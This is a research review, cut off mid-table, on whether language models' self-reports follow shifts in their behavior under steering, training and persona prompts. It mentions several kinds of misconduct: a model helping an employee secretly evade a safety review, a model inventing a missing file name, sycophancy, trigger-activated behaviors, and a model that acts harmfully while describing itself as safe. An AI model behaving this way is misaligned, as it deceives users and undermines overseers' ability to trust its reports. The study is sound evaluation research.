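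The 32% depends on how the researchers averaged over models and methods, and another of their averages gives 14%. A larger problem is that players in both games take risks by naming large numbers. Removing the direction for large numbers may therefore remove part of the risky behavior and not just a misleading cue, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The test makes it unlikely that these directions work mainly through a general taste for risk, but it doesn't show that quantity and risk are separate in a card game.

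### How independent are the two sets of directions?

Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions that change behavior were nearly perpendicular to directions that change self-reports. The absolute cosine between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same or opposite ways. On average, it was 0.41 higher between two directions that change the same output than between two that change different outputs.

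This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, roughly the size of these models' activations, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01, so unrelated directions will nearly always be close to perpendicular. The directions that change the same output also came from similar examples, which would make them alike regardless of their effects. Nearly perpendicular directions can also have the same effect, and Kocielnik and colleagues cite a search that found hundreds of such directions for a single behavior.

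A small overlap can also have a large effect. For one set of task instructions, removing the surface features shortened the vector by only 5% but reduced its effect by 59%. The removed part was about 31% as long as the original vector. The researchers therefore had to test whether the small overlap between the two sets of directions mattered.

They used two kinds of removal. In the first, they took the steering vectors that move one output and subtracted the directions that move the other, using the formula above. Task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behavior and 102% of their effect on self-reports, and own choices kept 92% of their effect on behavior. The effects therefore do not depend on the small overlap between the vectors.

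For the second kind of removal, the researchers left the steering vector intact but subtracted the other directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, so that no later computation could use them. This had larger effects. After they removed the own-choice directions, task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-reports. When they removed the 12 surface directions, steering no longer changed self-reports, whereas removing 12 random directions made almost no difference.

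Behavior and self-reports are thus separate where the experimenter adds the vector, but they may depend on some of the same later steps. These could just be the steps that turn internal information into a number, since both the games and the questionnaires require one. Removing the surface directions also changed the models' answers without steering, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer normally. Guo and colleagues found a closer link between answers and explanations in their patching experiment, but they had trained the model to explain those answers.

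Kocielnik and colleagues also found that steering can push self-reports and behavior in opposite directions in all four models.

### Trained changes that reach self-reports

Training can produce the link between behavior and self-report that most of these directions lack. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector, without an adapter, on choices between a risky and a safe option in many scenarios, where neither option was labeled as risky or safe. They adjusted the vector until adding it made Gemma 3 12B consistently choose one kind of option, then asked the model about its attitude to risk. The vector produced correct self-descriptions at least as often as a LoRA adapter did, which fits their view that training pushes a model toward one general concept.

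Bozoukov and colleagues extended the experiment to insecure code and to a game where the model must get the user to say a secret word without saying it first. They began with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. They extracted the main direction of change from the adapter's effects on the activations, and also trained a vector from scratch. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

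| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Main direction of the adapter's changes | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One vector reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on self-descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues write that it recovers the full behavior, but the self-description scores don't measure how often the steered models took risks or wrote insecure code. The trained vector must have affected behavior to some extent, because they trained it on examples of that behavior. It is unknown how closely the self-descriptions matched the size of the change in behavior.

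The vectors for risk and insecure code were also nearly perpendicular. A risk vector made the model describe its code as insecure only about 20% of the time, and an insecure-code vector made it describe itself as risk-seeking about 10% of the time. The vectors therefore did not give the model a general ability to describe itself. Each one seems to have activated a particular concept, which the model then used in its answer.

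### Why the results differ

#### Optimizing or averaging

Averaging picks up every difference between two sets of examples, including features that don't affect the output, while training adjusts a vector for its effect on the output. This could explain why trained vectors change choices when vectors averaged from trait descriptions don't. On a task about numerical functions, Wang and colleagues found that trained vectors had little in common with averaged ones. But trained vectors from different runs also differed from each other, and they did not compare trained and averaged vectors for risk.

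However, steering along averaged directions can change both behavior and self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi told models to be happy or sad, interested or bored, and so on, and averaged the activations during their responses. Steering along the resulting directions changed the tone of replies in every model, as rated by a judge model. It also changed self-ratings of the same quality in 25 of 32 cases, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9. But the rating was more closely related to the direction for its own quality than to the directions for the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Another limitation is that "behavior" here means the tone of a reply, which a trait description may change more easily than the number of cards a model turns over.

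Training doesn't always change both behavior and self-report either. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models trained to have a certain personality did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse on tests of their responses to situations and their writing style. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model they trained to take risks only after a certain trigger. Their trained vector produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples, but training made the model worse at reporting that it had a trigger.

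Kutsyk and Zieliński combine averaging with training. They saw no reason to expect the averaged direction for a behavior to influence what a model says about itself, so they trained an adapter that keeps the direction active while the model answers questions about its behavior. With the adapter, models gave at least some correct reports of each of the seven hidden behaviors, while an adapter trained on a random direction produced none. The researchers also tried steering alone on one dataset, but it did not produce the same effect.

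Activating a direction for a behavior may not make a model report that behavior. If a model has learned to answer in French, keeping that direction active can make it answer the self-report question in French instead of reporting that it switches to French. The researchers had to add a second training term, built from pairs of responses that either mention a style or use it, to keep the model describing the behavior in English.

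#### Varied or narrow examples

The range of examples may matter more than how the experimenter turns them into a vector. Wang and colleagues trained on risky choices in many scenarios, which have little in common besides risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built each own-choice direction from 32 or 60 boards of one game, where a direction for larger numbers would also fit the examples. One of their two methods fitted a statistical model to the activations instead of averaging them, and it gave the same result. This is some evidence that averaging isn't the cause, although the statistical model was fitted to tell boards apart, not to change the language model's choices.

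#### The questions

The questions differed as well. Bozoukov and colleagues asked whether the model preferred "risk or safety", or which way its training had changed its choices between lotteries. These questions ask about the trained behavior and include the relevant concept among the possible answers. A questionnaire item about whether a model is talkative has far less to do with how it chooses between lotteries. Kocielnik and colleagues' steered models might show a change on Bozoukov and colleagues' questions that the two questionnaires did not detect.

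#### The models

Differences between models probably explain less. Kocielnik and colleagues found the same broad pattern in four models from different developers, and Bozoukov and colleagues' Gemma-2-9B was only slightly larger than those. Still, one direction derived from card-game choices moved DOSPERT scores by 15 units toward risk in Ministral and by 4.3 units toward caution in Llama. The researchers also acknowledge that the random directions are a poor baseline for comparing models on DOSPERT.

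The narrow examples and the questionnaire's indirect questions seem the most likely reasons for the difference. An experimenter could test this by training one vector on card-game choices and another on varied choices in the same model, then asking direct questions and giving the questionnaire while steering with each vector. If only the vector from varied choices changed the self-descriptions, the range of examples would explain the difference. If both vectors changed the answers to direct questions but not the questionnaire scores, the type of question would explain it.

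### Misleading demonstrations

A self-report can also change because of the prompt while the intervention stays the same. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad (2026) built directions for joy, anger, fear and calm in three models. Steered models first answered 20 questions about their state. The same models, without steering, then reported what they would say under a named intervention, such as steering toward fear. Some prompts included example answers from steering toward a different emotion.

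Konrad scored each report by

pull = S(report, answer under wrong emotion) − S(report, answer under named emotion)

where S measures the overlap in content words, from 0 for none to 1 for the same words. A positive pull means that the report is closer to the answers for the wrong emotion. In the lower three rows, the model first had to state which emotion the examples came from, and the prompt either gave no label, the correct label or a false one. Those rows use a different answer format, so they are comparable only with one another.

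| Example answers in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| From the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| From the wrong emotion, no label | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| From the wrong emotion, correct label | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| From the wrong emotion, false label | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

Misleading examples shifted the reports toward the wrong emotion in all three models, even though the question named the right one. Correct labels reduced this shift to about zero. In Gemma and Llama, false labels produced a clear shift, so the reports depended on both the content of the examples and what the prompt said about them.

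The effects are small. The steered models' own answers would score between −0.75 and −0.96, so even without examples the reports hardly resembled the right answers. The test also can't show whether a steered model has access to its own state, because no vector was active while the model reported. The model had only the name of the intervention and the examples to work from.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test in which the vector is active during the report. The experimenter adds a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one example, the model reported an injected thought before the concept could have influenced the text it was writing. These reports are about the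 vector rather than a change in behavior, but they meet the paper's requirement that a report change when the internal state does.

Konrad's experiment suggests also requiring that the report stay the same when only the examples in the prompt change. A steering experiment could check both requirements by asking the same questions with the vector on and off, each time with and without misleading examples. If the answers changed with the examples but not with the vector, a correct answer to one version of the prompt would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

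## Changing behavior with system prompts and personas

Most products built on language models use a system prompt, so developers shift behavior this way more often than any other. These shifts are also the hardest to interpret, because the instruction is still in the model's context when it reports on itself. If the prompt contains "You are cautious", the model can describe itself as cautious by repeating the word, whether or not the prompt changed its behavior.

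Consider an invented example with the card game from the steering experiments, in which turning over more cards means taking more risk.

| System prompt | Cards turned over | Self-rated love of risk (0–10) | Number of cards the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| "You are cautious", and the prompt works | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| "You are cautious", and the prompt has no effect | 12 | 2 | 5 |

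The self-rating is the same in the last two rows, so an experimenter who collected only ratings would conclude that the prompt had worked both times. A predicted number of cards can at least be checked against the game. But the correct prediction in the middle row is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone who read the prompt would expect fewer cards. If the model in the last row had predicted 12, its answer would have reflected information that isn't in the prompt. The informative cases are therefore those where an instruction fails or has an unexpected effect.

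The low rating in the last row may not be a mistake either, since the model could be playing a cautious character and answering as that character would.

### Persona prompts and two behaviors

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a persona, which is a description of a character to adopt. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers built the personas from trait keywords, using three prompting methods from earlier work, and tested each persona on a behavior that goes with the trait in people:

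- Agreeable people tend to conform. The models answered moral dilemmas that have no objectively correct answer, then saw each one again after a user had stated the opposite opinion. The sycophancy score counts how often they switched to the user's side.
- People with good self-regulation, meaning self-control and a focus on goals, tend to take fewer risks. The models played the Columbia Card Task, the same card game as in the example.

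The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given the persona. If the coefficient for a score is β, a one-standard-deviation rise in that score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β. The ranges cover the three prompting methods.

| Persona | Coefficient for the self-rated trait | Coefficient for the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
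| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

For the agreeable persona, a self-rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by at least 37, while a sycophancy score one standard deviation higher multiplied them by at most 1.4. This difference is too large to ignore, even though the two columns are not strictly comparable because the researchers entered six trait scores together but only one behavior at a time.

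In their introduction, Han and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.03 (p = 0.67) for sycophancy, but the effect was statistically significant (p < .001) with at least one prompting method. None of the effects on risk-taking was statistically significant.

The large effect on self-ratings is unsurprising, since the personas consisted of trait words and the questionnaires asked about the same traits. Under the self-regulation persona, however, self-rated conscientiousness was an even better sign of the persona (4.2 to 4.8) than self-rated self-regulation. Rather than only copying the trait words, the models evidently inferred what else a self-controlled person would say about themselves, but they could do that from the prompt alone.

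The weak effect on behavior is harder to interpret. A persona prompt for agreeableness doesn't require the model to abandon its moral opinions, and a friendly assistant can politely keep them. The expectation that it will give in comes from research on people, which predicted these models' behavior poorly even without personas. Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the associations between self-rated traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The persona experiment is good evidence that a trait rating doesn't predict these two behaviors, but weaker evidence that models misreport what a prompt has done to them, because the questionnaires had no questions about giving in to users or turning over cards.

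### Specific questions and separate conversations

Most of the same researchers addressed this problem in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about the exact behavior in the test. For example, the questionnaire covers whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the specific questions cover whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The specific questions follow the theory of planned behavior, a psychological theory in which intentions lead to actions. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, whereas broad personality traits rarely correlate with it above 0.20.

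The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, the moral dilemmas, an honesty task, and an implicit bias task. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence in its factual answers matched their accuracy, and how that confidence changed on review. The implicit bias task measured how strongly a model linked social groups with stereotypes.

For each model, the researchers first varied the temperature, the random seed and the wording of the system prompt, and computed the correlation between self-reports and behavior across these settings. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations. Finally, they replaced the varied settings with 30 character descriptions. The table gives the correlations for the specific questions, combined across models.

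| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Specific questions clearly predicted behavior better than personality traits did. In the same conversation, even the most predictive trait correlated with behavior at only 0.06 to 0.07 on the first three tasks.

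#### When the questionnaire acts as an instruction

But much of the agreement between self-reports and behavior within one conversation arose because the questionnaire worked as an instruction. The researchers wrote two questionnaires for every task, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one was about relying on independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked about, although nothing in the prompt told them to.

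This explains why the correlation for sycophancy vanished when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent between the two setups (0.59), but their behavior was not (−0.02). If a developer asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation, its self-report could match its behavior well, but that match would be absent in deployment, where users don't begin with a questionnaire.

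Agreement on honesty and the inverse relation on implicit bias lasted across conversations, but the scoring may have produced part of both. Kocielnik and colleagues set the sign of the behavior score according to the policy in the questionnaire. For example, a model might have a bias score of 0.5 in every run and always agree more with a policy of unbiased sorting than with a policy of fast, intuitive sorting. Reversing the sign for one policy would then turn the constant 0.5 into two values, 0.5 and −0.5, which correlate perfectly with the questionnaire answers even though the behavior never changed. This scoring would also explain why implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent between conversations in every model (0.90 to 1.00).

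The researchers also analyzed the differences between the two policies and report that the implicit bias result still holds. They acknowledge that the honesty task doesn't allow a clean version of this check.

#### More stable reports, unchanged behavior

Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior. Without personas, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had kept a positive correlation between the two across separate conversations. With personas, the correlation was weaker in both models, and no other model gained one.

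The greater stability is expected if models take their answers from the persona, because both conversations contain the same description. The shared description makes the reports more repeatable but not more accurate.

#### Writing style as an exception

Kocielnik and colleagues note that earlier studies found high correlations between models' questionnaire scores and the text they wrote under the same persona. They consider these correlations real but don't expect them to carry over to behavior such as sycophancy. A persona can easily change the tone of a model's writing, which is closely related to the persona description, but a decision in a card game is much less closely related to it.

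A comparison of 25 models without personas supports the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduces 300 items about model behavior, such as excessive refusals, hedging and unrequested detail, because questionnaires made for people may miss the ways in which models differ. Self-reports still failed to match behavior, except on verbosity, which is also a property of the writing itself.

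### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Zeng and colleagues asked models whether a particular edit to the user's message would change their answer. They did not test personality or edit the system prompt. As in other tests of self-prediction, they checked each prediction against separate runs, here with and without the edit.

The prompts came from four public test sets on mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. The 17 edits included a false hint that the answer is 42 and a warning that similar requests had led to harm. The benchmark also has eight other kinds of question, such as which of three edits would most likely change the answer.

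#### Accuracy and skill

Six frontier models averaged 75.6% on the yes-or-no question. Because a constant answer can also score well, Zeng and colleagues report

skill = score − score of the best simple rule

where the simple rule for a yes-or-no question is to give the same answer every time. Averaged over the nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a skill of +0.147 on a scale that goes up to 1.

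Even this result may overstate the models' skill. Two of the nine tasks, predicting the full response and writing an edit that changes the answer, have a baseline of zero, so any partial success counts as skill. For the models they ran themselves, the researchers note that these two tasks contribute most of the positive average.

An error in the opposite direction is also likely. The researchers drew only one response per prompt when comparing the 18 models, and the reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran at temperature 1. Some answers must have changed by chance, as in Kaplan's comparison of two samples from the same model, and self-knowledge would not help a model predict those changes.

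#### Taking an edit at its word

The errors Zeng and colleagues describe follow a common pattern. For example, one problem asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The answer is 623. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds, one pound less than the calculated weight. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. But both models predicted that their answers would stay the same because they would trust the calculation.

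Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason, and it was right. The note changed its answer in only 3 of 10 runs. All three models described what a careful solver ought to do, which happened to match how one of them behaved.

Opus 4.7 made the opposite error on a puzzle that ended by asking for a smaller number than the calculation suggests. It ignored this request in all five runs, yet chose it when asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer. Removing the request did not change the answer, but removing the instruction to answer in hours changed it every time.

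An edit to a programming task added a request for three helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". These names resemble the commands for a loop, a block of code that repeats. Opus 4.7 used explicit loops in two of five runs without the edit and in all five with it. It had predicted no change, on the grounds that the edit didn't require loops.

In each case the model predicted the effect from what the edit literally asked for or from how it ought to respond. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

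Encouraging a model to think about itself doesn't seem to do much to help it predict its own answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to alter an input, such as the description of a house, until their own answer would change. Telling the models to imagine seeing the altered version in a new conversation left the results largely unchanged. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical way to get around this problem by replacing the self-report with a measurement. The model sends the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and reads the answer.

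#### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the models' recorded behavior. Average skill rose in all three, and training on one kind of question often helped with others.

The gains were modest. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B went from −0.007 to a peak of +0.070 after training on questions about how likely an edit was to change its answer. A run with 13 times as much data peaked at only +0.037 and then declined. Part of any gain may come from better formatting, because an answer the scoring program can't read gets the worst possible score.

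The improvement also didn't depend on a model's access to itself. After training, Qwen could predict the effect of edits on Llama better than Llama could, so a stronger model that has learned how prompts generally affect models can apparently make such predictions without self-knowledge. However, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b did show an advantage for self-prediction on one kind of question.

### Separating an instruction from its effect

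#### Prompts that don't name the behavior

If a prompt changes a behavior without mentioning that behavior, a model can't report the change correctly by repeating the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* contains several natural examples. A system prompt rule to respond with "NO other text" led a model to invent a file name when a file it needed was missing. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, a line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold" led it to help an employee secretly get around a safety review. Neither instruction mentions inventing file names or evading oversight.

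The effects can be large. Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short function does in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

In the self-prediction training described earlier, the researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed a behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The ineffective edits were plausible because an investigating model had selected each one as worth testing. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B became substantially better at distinguishing effective edits from ineffective ones.

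#### Instructions that a model only partly follows

A second design uses instructions with known but different effects. An experimenter could write several prompts that call for caution in equally strong terms and measure how many cards the model turns over under each. If one prompt lowers the number from 12 to 4 and another only from 12 to 11, a model that bases its predictions only on the wording will predict about the same number for both, while a model with accurate information about the prompts' effects will predict about 4 and 11.

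Zeng and colleagues' benchmark partly covers this, since it includes instructions that models sometimes ignore, such as the request for a smaller number. The two persona studies don't report a test of this kind, though they would be well suited to one because their personas changed behavior so little.

#### Another model with the same prompt

The third design is the usual comparison with a second model, which reads the same prompt and predicts what the first model will do.

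In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 saw the same conversations and questions as the trained Qwen models. The Qwen models' scores for distinguishing effective from ineffective edits were within 0.03 of Opus's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus had no training on Qwen's behavior, so a strong outside reader can predict which edits are effective about as well as the model itself, even for prompts that don't name the behavior.

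Neither persona study reports this comparison, though it would be easy to run. A second model could read the persona, fill in the questionnaire on the first model's behalf and predict its choices. The experimenter could also ask the first model, without the persona, how it would behave with that persona. If these answers matched the self-reports given under the persona, producing those self-reports would require no information beyond the text of the prompt.

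The most demanding version combines the designs and looks for prompts whose effects the second model predicts incorrectly. If the first model predicts those effects correctly, it has information that the text doesn't give an outside reader. But if the experimenter selects only prompts that the second model got wrong, the first will look better even if both are guessing. The experimenter would also need to check how often the second model is right where the first is wrong.

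## What a gap between behavior and report can show

When a model's behavior changes, its self-reports may change to match or stay the same, and either result can have several causes. The cause matters to developers because it affects whether the reports will still be accurate after the next change.

### Six explanations

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model:

- Shared computation: some of the internal steps that produce the behavior also produce the report, so a change to those steps affects both. Self-simulation is an example.
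- Learned self-description: the training that changed the behavior also changed how the model describes itself, but the description doesn't depend on the behavior. A push toward the concept of risk, for instance, could lead a model both to gamble and to call itself bold.
- Inference from training data: the model has learned what its training examples have in common and reports that, much as it would report a fact about a city.
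- Generic prior: the model describes AI assistants in general.
- Unexpressed information: the model has information about its new behavior but denies it, or can't turn it into the kind of answer that the question requires.
- Damage: training has made the model worse at answering questions about itself.

The table shows when each explanation predicts each outcome.

| Explanation | Tracking | Lag | Partial updating | Report moves alone |
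|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | Yes, even on prompts unlike the training data | Only if the shift bypasses the shared steps | If the shift affects only some of the shared steps | Only if something changes the reporting itself |
| Learned self-description | Yes, if training changes both | If later training changes only the behavior | If the description fits only some situations | If later training changes only the description |
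| Inference from training data | If the data reveal the new behavior | If they don't, or if the shift involved no training | If they reveal part of it | If the model fails to learn the behavior they show |
| Generic prior | Only by coincidence, if the new behavior is typical | Yes, if the old behavior was typical | By coincidence, on items where the new behavior is typical | No |
| Unexpressed information | Only if the question gets past the obstacle | Yes, if the model falls back on its old answer | If some question formats get past the obstacle | If training changes what the model will admit |
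| Damage | No | Rarely, since most errors match neither behavior | Apparently, if random answers fall midway on a scale | Yes, as new errors |

The outcome alone seldom identifies the cause, so an experimenter also has to test the conditions in the table. Accuracy on unchanged prompts helps identify damage, and triggers can help identify a learned self-description. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that self-reports get worse when a behavior appears only after a trigger. We would expect this if training teaches the model a word for the behavior but not for the condition that triggers it. If the same computation produces the behavior and the report, the model should report the behavior correctly whenever the question includes the trigger.

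A model's self-reports and behavior may share computation even if a test changes only the reports. Kocielnik and colleagues steered models with trait descriptions, which changed their questionnaire answers but not their gambling. This shows that something other than behavior can change a report, but the same reports could still depend on behavior when nobody steers the model.

The table also assumes that the behavior changed first. If researchers train the reports, the behavior may instead change to match them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded a model for explanations that mentioned what had influenced its decisions, using labels made once from the original model. The paper warns that part of the improvement may come from the decisions moving toward those labels. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by finishing the self-prediction training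 before they shifted the behavior.

### From "the report followed" to privileged access

*Would this change your answer?* defines privileged access as information about a model's internal state that the model has and an outside observer lacks. The argument from tracking to privileged access needs three premises:

1. The reports moved toward the new behavior.
2. They moved because the behavior did.
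3. They used information that an outside observer doesn't have.

A model's self-reports can come to fit its behavior better without the reports changing. After Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict properties of single responses, its self-reports on discrimination fit its behavior better, but only because its behavior had become more typical.

If a model's self-reports change, its change in behavior may not be the cause. When Vaugrante and colleagues corrected their smallest trivia model, its self-rating fell sharply but its harmfulness fell only slightly.

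A model's self-report may depend on its behavior and still contain no information that only the model has. In *Would this change your answer?*, a second model that learned from the same examples predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model predicted its own.

Whether the last premise holds also depends on what the observer is allowed to use. Singh and colleagues point out that the models Plunkett and colleagues tested had privileged access compared with someone who sees a single conversation, but not compared with someone who may sample the models' choices and calculate the weights. They also describe a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

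A model may predict its own behavior better than a second model does for mundane reasons. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* points to differences in training data and learning. Singh and colleagues add that a model's later layers can already use its internal states, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. This advantage is real, but it comes from the architecture and requires no special process for self-examination.

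### From "the report lagged" to no self-knowledge

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. The question was about the behavior that changed.
2. A model with information about its new behavior would give it when asked.
3. A model that can't report its behavior in this test has no self-knowledge.

The question was about something else when Kocielnik and colleagues changed how many cards models turned over, because their questionnaires didn't cover card games.

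Agarwal's cooking experiment casts doubt on the premise that a model will report the information it has. The trained models left garlic and butter out of their ingredient lists but seldom named them as ingredients they avoided. Agarwal had expected reward training to preserve more of the ability to report than imitation training did, but found the reverse and describes reward training as more destructive. However, a habit of not producing the word "garlic" would lower the score just as much as damage to that ability would. Asking the models about ingredients that the training didn't target would help distinguish the two explanations.

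The last premise fails in an experiment from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). They trained Qwen3-32B on the task from *Self-Interpretability*, in which a model chooses on behalf of 100 characters with random preferences. The training contained no self-reports. The table gives correlations at two points in that run.

| Checkpoint | Choices with intended preferences | Reports with choices |
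|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it reported, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The early model could evidently work out its preferences but not state them directly. An experimenter who tested only direct reports at the first checkpoint would have concluded that the model couldn't describe what it had learned, and might have inferred that it had no self-knowledge yet. The comparison between direct and reasoned reports comes from a single run, so it needs repeating.

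The failure of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, depended on where training stored the preferences. The model learned to choose well but reported badly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can only use preferences stored early enough in the network. They don't know why longer training moves the larger model's preferences to earlier layers.

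The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so the models tended to report their preferences backward. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. A model with no information should score about zero, so a consistent reversal suggests that some information reached the report in the wrong form. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in tests of sycophancy, where some models rated themselves strongest where they failed. For one type of question, using other data to learn when to reverse the answers raised their correlation with behavior from 0.23 to 0.35.

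A lagging report therefore supports a narrower conclusion: at that point in training, that way of asking didn't bring out the new behavior.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that a test must meet before success counts as introspection. One is privileged access, which means that nobody could solve the test from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation of the model's own states, such as "my answer was a guess".

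Second-order computation requires more than using an internal state. A model uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, but we would not call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare this distinction to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

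Accurate reports can't show which kind of process produced them. For example, a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. This rule could detect steering reliably without representing anything about itself.

Singh and colleagues found a related ambiguity in tests where researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices. In the usual design, a model that detects only that something is unusual scores as well as one that detects the injection. The team therefore added trials that used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections, and they couldn't distinguish the two even when "altered prompt" was one of the possible answers. The wider dispute continues, and Shiller's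 *LLM Introspection* (2026) calls a year of such results "fairly messy".

#### Applying the conditions to shift tests

How the experimenter changes the behavior mostly determines whether a shift test meets the condition of privileged access. A test that names the new behavior in a system prompt doesn't meet it, because the answer is in the input. Tests that use fine-tuning or steering can meet it if the new behavior is unusual and the question doesn't reveal that behavior. Singh and colleagues accept that the random preferences in *Self-Interpretability* control well for this. But training data are not part of the input, so a model can meet this condition and still report what it inferred from its training.

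None of the shift tests described so far establishes second-order computation, because a model that simulates its response and reads off the second letter needs no representation of itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the questions from a knowledge test and asked them to predict how well another, named model would do. The predictions fit the predicting model's own behavior (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Apparently the models worked through the questions themselves, and their own results affected their predictions about others. This process yields information about the predicting model without identifying it as information about that model. The finding is tentative, because a related advantage in self-prediction did not reappear in the final test data.

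Finding a shared computation also doesn't settle whether a model introspects, because researchers use different criteria. Guo and colleagues' patching results suggest that their model's explanations reuse part of the process behind its answers. Atkinson and colleagues would count an accurate report with such a causal link as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate representation, and a model can produce a report without one by merely reusing the answer.

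They list three kinds of evidence that would make it more plausible that a model has such a representation. In a model that has learned to gamble, a representation of its own taste for risk should be active across different kinds of risk, from investments to sports. The model should also use the representation, perhaps by warning a user that its advice is riskier than most. Finally, the representation should be separable from its usual cues, so that a story about someone else's gamble doesn't activate it.

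#### Is tracking enough?

A developer might reply that reports only have to track behavior to be useful. Guo and colleagues claim only this, and explicitly do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend using self-reports in addition to behavioral tests, but warn that a model capable of deception might misreport selectively. Singh and colleagues themselves mention a metal strip that bends as it warms. Such a strip works well as a thermometer, although saying that it represents the temperature adds little.

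The reply succeeds against the requirement of second-order computation. If a model's reports reliably show that it has become more sycophantic, a developer can act on them whatever kind of representation produced them. The reply works less well against questions about cause, because developers also want to rely on reports in situations they can't test. A learned self-description might match the behavior in every test and stop matching it after the next round of training. A report that shares a computation with the behavior is more likely to stay correct.

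### Eight places where a self-prediction can fail

A mismatch between report and behavior can also come from the experiment. Blandfort and Pawar divide a test of self-prediction into eight links, numbered 0 to 7. Links 1 to 5 lead from the researchers' question to a prediction, and links 6 and 7 lead from the model's disposition to a behavior score. Link 0 contains the assumptions that connect the two.

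Their list can help diagnose a lagging self-report in Weckauff and colleagues' experiments. After training on harmful security advice, Qwen 2.5 32B gave at least one harmful response in ten tries on 97% of prompts. When asked which of two AI systems it resembled more, it still always picked the safe one.

| Link | Step | Possible failure in this case |
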